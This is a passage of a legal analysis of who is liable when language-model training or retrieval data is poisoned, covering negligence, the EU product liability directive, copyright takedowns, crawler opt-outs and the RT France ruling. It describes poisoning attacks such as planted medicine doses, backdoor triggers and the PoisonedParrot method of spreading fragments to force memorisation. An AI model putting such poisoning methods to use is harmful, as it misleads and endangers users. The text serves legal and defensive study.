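A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and an injury that the breach caused. National laws differ, but English and American courts both follow this outline.

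Companies normally have to take reasonable care not to injure the people who use what they sell, but courts are more hesitant to impose that duty when the injury comes from words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopaedia, and both needed liver transplants. An American appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A chatbot provider would rely on that case, but Putnam had neither written nor edited the encyclopaedia, whereas the provider's own software composes the answer.

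To decide whether a company has breached its duty, American judges often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant should have taken a precaution if its burden (B) was less than the probability of the loss (P) times the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a provider could check every dose in its chatbot's answers against a medical reference work. In this invented example, the check costs €400,000 a year, there is a 5% chance each year that a planted dose injures someone, and one serious injury costs €3 million. The expected loss, P × L, is then €150,000 a year, so the provider may skip the check. But a chatbot can give the same wrong dose to many people. If ten people would be hurt before anyone noticed, L rises to €30 million and P × L to €1.5 million,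 so the provider should make the check. Even if it caught only 60% of planted doses, it would prevent an expected loss of €900,000 a year, more than twice its cost. The provider would not have to pay doctors an invented €40 million a year to vet all the medical text used in training, because that is far more than the expected loss they would prevent even if they caught every false dose.

Nobody knows the real value of P, and each side would hire an expert to argue for a value that helps its case. But P is higher if the provider has been warned. If researchers had told the provider that someone was planting false doses, and P was therefore 20%, the provider should have made the check even to protect a single victim, because P × L would be €600,000.

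The provider might reply that none of its competitors makes such a check. Hand had already rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

How hard it is to prove causation depends on which precaution the reader says was missing. A reader who says there should have been a dose check only has to show that the check would have stopped the answer, whichever page the figure came from. But a reader who says the training data should have been filtered has to trace the answer to a page that the filter would have removed, which is very difficult. The dose check is therefore the better basis for a case.

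The provider would also blame whoever planted the page. A third party's deliberate wrongdoing often breaks the chain of causation, but not under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, if the risk of that wrongdoing is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. English courts are more reluctant to hold people liable for what others did. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords cleared the owner of an empty cinema after vandals started a fire there, because the owner had no reason to expect it. A chatbot provider would have more trouble with that argument, since its own service delivered the dangerous dose and it had reason to expect such attacks. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions data poisoning, and *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

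It should make no difference that the attacker was a hostile state, because the provider only has to foresee the kind of attack, not who will carry it out. The provider's better argument is that the reader ignored the correct dose on the packet. A court might reduce the compensation for that reason.

### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, so the reader would not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether installed or used online. If a chatbot provider builds on another company's defective model, the reader can sue both. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the reader can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the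 EU.

The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December". Unless its provider substantially modifies it, a chatbot released earlier remains under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a substantial modification.

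Member states have to put an EU directive into national law before one private party can sue another under it. Hungary did so in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. But five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its presentation, its foreseeable use and any safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. A backdoor fits this definition fairly well, because it is a hidden weakness that an attacker can exploit. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) also interprets the directive as covering a product's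 protection against harmful influence from other software or devices, "including corrupt data". The institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, had worked on proposals for the reform.

The reader in Case B would argue that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to give a potentially lethal dose taken from an obscure website. The provider would answer that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. Its standard warning about mistakes would not be enough, because under the directive a manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by adding a warning. But an injury does not prove that the product was defective. The European Law Institute points out that some software errors are unavoidable and that the law does not demand absolute safety. National courts will therefore have to decide how reliable a chatbot must be about medicines.

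The reader would get considerable help in proving the claim. Anyone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant material, which in Case B could include the pages the chatbot fetched and the company's own tests on doses. The court must protect trade secrets and keep the disclosure proportionate. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the reader shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury.

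Even after full disclosure, the technology may be too complex for the reader to prove a defect or its link to the injury. The court must then presume whichever of these the reader has shown to be likely, without requiring the reader to explain how the model works. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. Christiane Wendehorst, a Vienna law professor and a main author of the European Law Institute's study, called the presumption for complex cases a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how national courts will apply it (Bertuzzi, 2024, *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*).

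Companies can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available would not have revealed the defect. This state-of-the-art defence is weak in Case B, because anyone could have found the error by comparing the chatbot's doses with a medical reference work. It is much stronger for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. But the knowledge that counts can include anything discovered while the manufacturer still controls the product, which for an online chatbot means until the provider withdraws it. If researchers find a way to detect such backdoors before then, the provider can no longer rely on what was unknown at launch. Member states may abolish the defence for particular types of product.

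Under Article 13, the act of a third party, such as the planter, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The directive's example is someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. A provider with a defective chatbot therefore has to pay the reader in full, even if a foreign state planted the dose and nobody can find its contractor. The reader's negligence can still reduce the award. National law decides whether the reader's choice to take the medicine weakens the causal link, so the answer may differ between countries.

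### Horseradish and the problem of information

All of this depends on whether the directive covers the chatbot's answer. Under Recital 13, "Information is not, however, to be considered a product." The recital gives the content of media files and e-books as examples.

The leading case is close to Case B. On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, recommended leaving grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product. The Court treated the advice as a service and the paper as the medium that carried it, so the mistake was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics. The 1985 directive therefore did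 not apply, although the reader could still bring a claim based on fault.

A chatbot provider can use the same reasoning. Its software ran as designed, and the reader was hurt by following advice, not by anything the computer did. If the reader had found the planted page through an ordinary search, nobody would call the page a defective product, and it seems arbitrary to treat it differently because a chatbot repeated it. The directive was adopted after *Krone* and expressly excludes information. A broad interpretation would also produce an odd result, because a newspaper could print an AI-written health column without strict liability, while a company that gave the same advice through a chatbot would be strictly liable.

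One reply is that a newspaper is paper that could carry any other words, whereas a chatbot's software produces its words when it runs. The directive expressly recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". If every harmful output in words counted as mere information, product liability would also not cover an app that wrongly told someone that a skin cancer was harmless, although the European Law Institute classifies such an app as a product. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a comment in the *European Review of Private Law*, agreed with the result in *Krone* but not with all the Court's arguments.

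The European Law Institute uses three variations on the horseradish case to suggest when an AI system's manufacturer should be liable for incorrect text. If the system merely displays someone's post that gives the wrong time, the text should have the same protection as a book. The manufacturer should be liable if the system composes the recipe itself from several sources, or if its training leads it to show a genuine but incorrect post instead of correct ones.

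This approach would help the reader in Case B more often than not, because the software generates any dose that the chatbot learned in training or worked into a summary. If the chatbot quoted the planted page word for word, the reader could still win by showing that it selected that page over the many pages that give the correct dose for any common medicine. The reader's claim would be weakest for a rare drug if the planted page was the only one available about it.

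The institute calls its view of chatbots tentative, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. But the institute's distinction fits the reasoning in *Krone* well, because it depends on whether the software's own operation produced the danger. The distinction could also encourage providers to quote sources instead of paraphrasing them, which would at least let users see where a dose came from.

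### Fault-based claims and the withdrawn directive

If the Court of Justice excludes some AI answers from product liability because they are information, European victims will have to rely on fault-based claims under national law, as *Krone* allows. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make those claims easier, but later withdrew it. The directive would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

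The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it published the formal withdrawal that October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025)). The European Parliament's internal market committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Without the directive, a reader who sues over a word-for-word quotation must rely on national law for any help with evidence.

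The European Parliament's centrist groups now disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament, discussed the case for new rules with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

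### No claimant in Case A

None of these rules would help in Case A, the planted story about a secret agreement to send conscripts abroad. The product liability directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. A voter who believed the story has suffered none of those harms. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, so an investor who sold shares because of the story could not recover the loss.

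Negligence law has much the same gap, because a company does not owe each citizen a duty to keep public debate accurate. A class action would not help, since it only combines claims that individuals already have. If the story named a minister who had supposedly signed the agreement, that minister might sue for defamation, but the suit would address only the harm to the minister's reputation and would not compensate anyone else for the damage to their understanding of the war.

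### American cases on chatbot answers

One of the first American judgments on a chatbot's false statements came in a defamation case. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed Walters's claim against OpenAI on three independent grounds. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no recoverable damage (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

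The ruling on fault matters most for Case B. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, and noted that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, cautions against reading much into such a weak case, but raises the concern that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard by which courts will judge it. The reader in Case B has a real injury and can name a specific missing precaution. But the court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors, and such warnings would help a provider more in Georgia than in the EU.

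A similar problem with information arises in American product liability law. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its Character.AI chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claim proceed. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claim arose from its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The judge was also "not prepared to hold" that a model's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE criticises that position in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

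A wrong dose looks like an idea or expression within the app. To benefit from *Garcia*, the reader in Case B would have to challenge the app's design instead, for example because the chatbot gave doses without checking them or treated an unknown website like a hospital's. The mushroom case offers some support, because the court suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product, even though the contents of a book are not.

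Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a further obstacle because it prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a chatbot quotes a planted page word for word, its provider can plausibly claim this protection. The claim is much weaker if the chatbot writes its own summary or answers from training, because the provider's software then helps to create the statement. According to the European Law Institute, courts disagree even about social media feeds, with some now treating a platform's selection of other people's posts as the platform's own speech and others still protecting it.

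Congress could settle some of these questions. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. The European Law Institute also lists the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a broader draft circulated in March 2026, among federal proposals on AI liability. Classifying a chatbot as a product would help the reader in Case B, but courts would still have to decide whether a false dose is a defect in the product or only information it provided.

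### Claims between businesses

Contamination can also injure the developer, who may have to retrain a model at great expense. Even if the developer can identify the person responsible, suing for fraud would be difficult, because fraud normally requires the victim to have relied on a false statement, and a developer that collects billions of pages does not believe each of them. The developer could argue that the contaminator published the pages precisely so that developers would use them. American law also recognises a claim for interfering with someone's property, but in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) California's highest court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had mass-emailed its staff, because the emails had not damaged or impaired the company's computers. A backdoor that makes a model malfunction would give the developer a better argument than large amounts of propaganda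 would. Even if the developer won, it would have difficulty collecting a judgment from a contractor in Crimea.

A company that buys a model or dataset can more usefully seek compensation from its supplier. Only individuals can recover under the EU directive, so the company has no claim of its own under it. But if the company sells a finished product and has to compensate an injured customer, national law may let it recover the money from the supplier of a defective component. The directive allows small software suppliers to have their business customers waive that right, and Bertuzzi raised the possibility that AI companies would ask for similar waivers in their licences. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on a large developer's model could then have to pay for a defect it did not create and could not see.

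The contract therefore matters a great deal. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* advises customers to ask for promises about data integrity, rights to audit the supplier, deadlines for reporting incidents and a term on who pays if the system causes harm. A careful supplier would not promise that text from the open web contains no falsehoods, but it could promise to block known campaign domains, keep searchable training records and tell customers within a few days if it finds contamination. A customer could prove a breach of those promises without showing that a planted page had changed any particular answer.

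Large customers such as banks and hospitals can negotiate terms like these, but a small firm usually has to accept the developer's standard contract. The developer has nobody to pass the loss to if the text came from a free archive such as Common Crawl.

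## Copyright and trade mark claims

A publisher whose articles a propaganda site has copied can act before any chatbot has injured anyone. Unauthorised copying is itself a legal wrong, so the publisher need not show that the article is false, that the copier wanted to influence AI or that a state paid for it. Contamination networks copy a great deal because it is a cheap way to fill a hundred websites. Large hosts and search engines already have procedures for copyright complaints, and a host that ignores a valid one risks paying damages, though it can often lawfully leave a story online if the only complaint is that it is false.

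### Taking down copied articles

Only the copyright owner, usually the newspaper or the journalist, or someone acting for the owner can complain, so a government, a misled reader or an AI company cannot. Machine translation is no defence, because owners also control translations of their work. It also makes no difference that the newspaper had put the article online for free. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports Maciej Szpunar's view that an online service that reuses such an article makes a new use of it, which falls within the publisher's exclusive right. Advocates General such as Szpunar advise the Court before it rules.

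The publisher could sue the site, but a judgment against TigerWeb would be as hard to enforce in Crimea as any other. An American host is a better target, because under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 it is safe from damages if it promptly removes material after a proper notice. The site's operator can ask the host to restore the page, but must then give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of an American court, which a contractor with a secret client would rarely want to do. The Russian host of the five Western Pravda sites could ignore the notice.

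A copyright complaint to a search engine works wherever the site's server is. Google removes infringing pages from its results and lowers the ranking of sites that receive many valid complaints, so a chatbot that relies on those results becomes less likely to find them. But the original publisher has to identify each copied page, and the Pravda network publishes millions of articles a year. A complaint also does not affect the old Common Crawl releases that developers have already downloaded.

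The larger difficulty is that the Pravda sites mostly copy outlets that have no reason to object. RT, RIA Novosti and TASS exist partly to spread the Russian government's account of events, and the network helps by translating their work into dozens of languages. The Kremlin's website licenses its text for anyone to republish with credit.

Networks that take their material from independent newspapers are more exposed to copyright claims. The security firm Recorded Future, which named Dougan's CopyCop network in 2024, found that the network used AI to rewrite articles from real news outlets with a political slant. Rewriting weakens the claim, however, because copyright protects an article's wording, not its facts. In Case A, the contractor wrote the story about conscripts, so the contractor or its client would own any copyright. A claim is more promising in Case B if the planter copied a page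 from a medical reference work and changed the dose, because the work's publisher would have a right to complain and a strong reason to do so.

A court case could achieve more than a series of notices. EU law lets copyright owners seek orders against internet providers, and courts have made providers block piracy sites. A judgment could also affect AI training directly, because signatories to the AI Act's Code of Practice would have to keep their crawlers off the network's sites. This duty would apply only if the court found persistent infringement on a commercial scale, which may be hard to show when the sites have few readers and earn little from advertising.

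### Cloned newspapers

A newspaper has an obvious motive to act when someone clones its name and design. The US government cited trade mark counterfeiting when it seized some of the Doppelgänger domains, but a newspaper can recover a domain without the government's help. For ".com" and many other endings, it can use the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, an arbitration procedure that registrars write into their contracts. The newspaper must show that the domain is confusingly similar to its trade mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. Impersonating a newspaper to spread propaganda is good evidence of bad faith, and the panel doesn't need to know who runs the site. If the newspaper wins, the registrar transfers the domain to it.

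The procedure is cheap but slow for this purpose. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency that handles many of these disputes, charges $1,500 for a simple case and usually takes about two months. Doppelgänger put most of its replacement sites online within a day of the American seizures.

If a newspaper goes to court instead, a propaganda site that sells nothing can also argue that it falls outside European trade mark law, which covers use "in the course of trade". The newspaper could add a copyright claim over its logo, photographs and page design. Trade marks are less useful against the Pravda network, which uses its own brand. "Pravda" means "truth" in Russian and several other languages, and so many real newspapers use the word that no single one could easily claim it.

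### The text-and-data-mining exception

Copyright also affects which pages developers may train on. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including commercial developers, copy works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find patterns. They must have lawful access to the works, and the owner must not have opted out.

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's articles and Google's chatbot Gemini. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises Advocate General Szpunar's non-binding advice of 3 November. Szpunar considers that the exception generally covers training language models. The German news site KIberblick reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) that, on this reading, lawful access rules out obviously illegal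 sources such as pirate sites.

A website full of unlicensed newspaper articles might count as such a source, which would give developers a legal reason to exclude it. But a developer cannot tell from a Pravda page whether RIA Novosti agreed to the copying. The right to sue would also belong to RIA Novosti, not to the misled public. A newspaper would struggle to find out that a model had been trained on an unlicensed copy of its article, because the AI Act's public summary of training content lists nothing more specific than domains.

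Szpunar takes a stricter view of answers based on retrieval. They may infringe a press publisher's right if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still report the facts. A newspaper could therefore use this right to stop a chatbot from reciting its article, but nobody could use it to stop a chatbot from repeating a planted claim in its own words.

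The right does not depend on accuracy either. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the legal definition of a press publication, which requires journalistic content and editorial control but not truth. The right belongs to publishers established in the EU, so TigerWeb could not claim it, but a propaganda outlet with an office in Budapest might.

### Opt-outs and the share of unreliable text

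Publishers usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a site crawlers may visit. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect valid opt-outs, but courts disagree about what form is valid. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) describes an Amsterdam ruling that blocking only certain AI crawlers was not enough to opt out.

The law could worsen the data that models learn from if reliable publishers opt out and propagandists don't. Reliable publishers opt out far more often. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political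 Biases*, found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual standards blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those with low standards. Both studies took their ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, so they do not independently confirm which outlets are reliable.

The robots.txt files may also exaggerate the gap. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group blocked the requests, regardless of their robots.txt rules. Most websites are also not news outlets, and in October 2026 Lawenda found opt-outs on only 0.70% of the German sites surveyed and 3.82% of the Czech ones, with Poland, Slovakia and Hungary in between.

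The effect on training data is less certain. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared two releases of FineWeb, a public dataset filtered from Common Crawl. The share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. They do not claim that opt-outs caused the fall, and part of it may have come for other reasons before OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. The dataset's educational quality, as scored by a language model, did not decline. Some large publishers, including *The Times* and *Le Monde*, let OpenAI's crawlers in under licence while blocking others, so any loss of reliable news probably most affects developers who cannot afford licences and depend on Common Crawl.

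Copying makes the problem worse because, as *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out, an owner cannot opt out every copy of a work. A network could take an article that a newspaper has withheld from crawlers, change a few sentences and make the altered version available to any crawler. The model would then learn from the false version but not the true one.

Opt-outs could also worsen data voids. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of how many facts a model knows, cut its candidate questions from 2,664 to 1,855 at one stage because websites used as sources for the answers had restricted AI use. The paper notes that the answer to an obscure question may appear on very few sites. If those sites opt out, few other pages would be left to counter a planted one.

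Whether a publisher allows retrieval depends on what it gets in return. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied also blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at a user's request, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. But AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results, can send sites visitors, and sites have mostly stayed in them. On 31 August 2026 Google let every site leave AI Overviews without losing its search ranking. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that a week later Google was still citing more than 99.5% of the 14,871 sites in the sample that block AI crawlers.

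The blocking gap is a poor reason to abolish the opt-out, because developers choose the mix of their training data. A developer that loses half its reliable news can also cut its unreliable news, or pay for licences.

### Planted text that creates an infringement

An attacker could also expose a developer to copyright claims. In *PoisonedParrot*, Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) made language models reproduce a protected passage that was not in their training data. They spread small fragments of the passage across ordinary-looking texts, none of which closely resembled it, and added those texts to the data. When given the opening of the passage, the models continued it about as faithfully as models trained on 30 exact copies.

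The attack also produced false evidence that the model had been trained on the passage. The statistical tests experts use to judge whether a text was in a model's training data gave stronger evidence for the passage than for most of the texts it was actually trained on. Existing defences largely failed. The researchers' own filter removed over 85% of the planted texts in the stronger versions of the attack, but also up to a fifth of the harmless ones.

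The experiments were small, using 32-word passages and further training existing models instead of building new ones. In the main tests, the planted texts made up 2% of the extra training data, and the attack weakened as that share fell. Planting 2% of all the training data for a commercial model would be a vast undertaking, so smaller datasets for specialised models are at more risk.

A developer caught in this way could be liable for infringement. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorised. American law does not require intent for infringement, although innocence can reduce the damages. If the copyright owner had planted the fragments, a court would probably treat the claim as fraudulent or find that the owner had consented, but the developer would have to prove who planted them. A hostile state could leave the lawsuits to genuine authors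 who knew nothing of the attack. The developer's best defence would be searchable training records showing where the fragments came from.

Szpunar would hold a provider responsible for such uses of retrieved press articles if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. A similar test for planted text would protect a developer who blocked the passage promptly after a complaint.

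### Nightshade and junk for crawlers

Some people corrupt training data to protect their own work. In 2024, a University of Chicago team released Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures so that a model trained on them can end up drawing a cat when asked for a dog. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a leading image generator's output for one word. The team wants to make unlicensed training so costly that developers prefer to pay artists.

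Website owners have similar tools for text. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages and can feed them nonsense. AI Labyrinth, from the internet company Cloudflare, also leads unwanted crawlers into generated pages, but these pages contain accurate, irrelevant facts to avoid spreading falsehoods.

A ban on deliberately corrupting training data would cover Nightshade and the nonsense pages, because they are made to corrupt it. The ban might be easier to apply to them than to the Pravda network, since Nightshade's makers state their purpose openly, while TigerWeb's client has said nothing.

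Exempting people who publish on their own pages would be a poor solution because it would protect TigerWeb, which runs its own sites, but not an illustrator who posts on a social network. Page ownership is a useful consideration for planted edits to Wikipedia, where the attacker is using a page that others maintain for a different purpose.

Consent to crawling is a better guide. An artist who alters a picture and tells AI crawlers to stay away harms only developers who ignore the request, whereas the English-language Pravda site offers crawlers a full directory of its pages. A court can check whether a site turns crawlers away or invites them without deciding what anyone intended. A contractor could disguise a campaign by adding an opt-out to its sites, but law-abiding crawlers would then skip them and the campaign would lose much of its effect.

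The absence of an opt-out proves much less. Many artists cannot edit the robots.txt file of the platform they use, and Lawenda found that platforms and hosting companies, rather than site owners, had set between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs in the five countries. A ban should therefore also require intent to deceive the model's users. The contractor in Case A wants the public to believe a false story, while an artist who uses Nightshade wants a developer to stop collecting their pictures.

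Even a clear opt-out should not excuse everything a website owner does to enforce it. An owner who punished crawlers for ignoring a robots.txt file by feeding them false medicine doses could injure the same reader as the attacker in Case B, though that reader had no part in the crawling.

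## The case against new duties: free expression and the meaning of corruption

A ban on corrupting training data could cover artists who alter their pictures, but sceptics of new duties worry more about ordinary political writing. They think most of the material on sites like Pravda's is lawful opinion, such as the claim that NATO provoked the war in Ukraine or that sanctions hurt Europe more than Russia. Anyone in Berlin or Chicago may publish the same opinions, and fact-checkers could not prove them false.

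A legal duty to keep corrupt material out of a model would require someone to decide what counts as corrupt. If the developer decides, it has good reason to remove too much, because a regulator could fine it for leaving planted material in but probably not for taking honest material out. If a government decides, officials would choose which accounts of a war a chatbot may learn. The people affected would also find it hard to object. The Digital Services Act requires a social network to tell users why it removed their posts, but a writer whose pages a developer drops from its training data would probably never find out.

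Some people need to know what a foreign state is saying, and removal could also hide it from them. A Polish journalist may ask a chatbot what Moscow is telling Polish farmers, and other people may want to know where a relative got a strange story about Ukraine. A model that had never been trained on RT would probably be worse at recognising RT's claims when they appeared under another name.

Sceptics add that the threat is too small to justify these burdens. Their free-expression objection is to the state telling developers which opinions to discard. It is weaker against voluntary filtering, because nobody has a right to a place in a training set and developers already discard most of the pages they collect.

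### Four definitions of corruption

Any duty needs a definition, and the obvious candidates give very different results. Consider four invented examples:

- A state broadcaster publishes slanted news under its own name.
- A network secretly run by a state poses as a group of local newspapers and republishes only true stories, nearly all about crimes by refugees.
- A maker of vacuum cleaners pays for 300 blog posts by invented customers so that chatbots will recommend its machines.
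- An activist adds accurate, well-sourced facts about a factory's pollution to Wikipedia, hoping that chatbots will repeat them.

| Definition | State broadcaster | Covert network | Vacuum cleaner maker | Activist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | Only its false reports | No | Yes, since the customers are invented | No |
| Source | Yes | Yes, once someone identifies the state | No | No |
| Deceptive behaviour | No | Yes | Yes | No, unless the activist uses fake accounts |
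| Intent to alter a model | Only with evidence of intent | Only with evidence of intent | Yes | Yes |

Falsity is the most familiar test, since courts apply it in fraud and defamation cases. It works well for the false medicine dose in Case B but badly for propaganda. In *Digital Challenges for Security and Democratic Politics*, Loik and Puusalu (2026) distinguish disinformation, which is deliberately false or misleading, from malinformation, which uses real facts to do harm. The covert network's crime stories are malinformation. Loik and Puusalu also consider disinformation the hardest kind to detect, because it often mixes half-truths with facts taken out of context.

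A definition by source is much easier to apply, because a developer needs only a list of names. But it would exclude a state broadcaster's football results along with its war coverage, and it would miss private deceivers. It would also give great power to whoever writes the list.

The EU's diplomatic service focuses on behaviour. Its concept of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) covers manipulative, intentional and coordinated conduct, by states or others, that threatens or could harm political processes. The covert network fits this definition whether or not its stories are true. The vacuum cleaner maker's conduct is also deceptive, but it is commercial rather than political, and EU consumer law already bans fake reviews.

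The concept of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is a tool for analysts, and the EU's diplomatic service describes most of the behaviour as legal. It would be too vague as a legal definition, since a harsh but honest campaign can also "harm" a political process. A law would have to specify the deception, such as posing as someone else or making one publisher look like a hundred. It should not treat anonymity as deception, because exiled journalists often have to hide who they are.

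A test based on intent to alter a model gives the strangest results, though it sounds closest to the problem. It would cover the activist and a health ministry that writes its vaccine pages so that chatbots will quote them, while the operators of the covert network could escape it by keeping quiet about their aims. Intent is more useful for backdoors, because a page containing a meaningless trigger phrase has no other likely purpose.

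Deceptive behaviour is therefore the best general definition of the four, with falsity added where a wrong fact could injure someone. RT publishes its website under its own name, so the site is not corrupt under this definition, and the EU needed a different justification for banning it.

### Why the EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT

RT France challenged the ban within days of the invasion of Ukraine, and the EU General Court (2022) rejected the challenge that July in *RT France v Council* (Case T-125/22). The judges accepted that the ban interfered with freedom of expression, which protects even ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such an interference must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the freedom intact, serve a recognised public interest and be proportionate.

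The Court readily found that the ban met the first three conditions. The EU treaties let the Council adopt sanctions, and a channel funded by the Russian state could foresee that large-scale support for the invasion might make it a target. The ban left the essence of freedom of expression intact because it was temporary and did not stop RT France from doing research and interviews in the EU or broadcasting elsewhere. Its aims were to protect public order and security in the EU and to press Russia to end the war.

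Most of the argument was about proportionality. The Court first examined whether Russia's leadership controlled the channel. The Russian state provided almost all of the channel's money, and RT's editor-in-chief had compared the group's role to that of the defence ministry. RT France claimed editorial independence but could not point to any law or public document that guaranteed it.

The Court then examined the channel's broadcasts, particularly those from the first four days of the invasion. Many guests described the attack as defensive, and presenters rarely challenged them. RT France replied that it had also invited people with other views, but the Court found that these guests did not restore the balance. The Court also relied on an international treaty that requires states to prohibit "propaganda for war".

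Finally, the Court considered milder measures and held that banning only certain content would be practically impossible on a rolling news channel, and that a banner or warning would have limited effect. It dealt with the public's right to receive RT's programmes in a single paragraph, reasoning that if the EU could lawfully stop the broadcasts, it could also stop people from receiving them.

Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *RT France v. Council*, called the judgment an arguably "deeply-problematic" application of European human rights law. The Council has also kept the ban in force for more than four years, longer than the Court's reasoning implied.

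Even if the judgment is right, it offers limited support for a duty to clean training data. The Court required both state control and propaganda for a war of aggression, so it did not approve a ban on falsehood or on everything a hostile state publishes. It also gave weight to the urgency of the first days of the war and to television's more immediate effect compared with print. Neither consideration would support a permanent duty to remove old text from a dataset. A targeted rule against chatbots that deliver RT's current war coverage would be much easier to defend.

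### Jacques Baud and the listing of commentators

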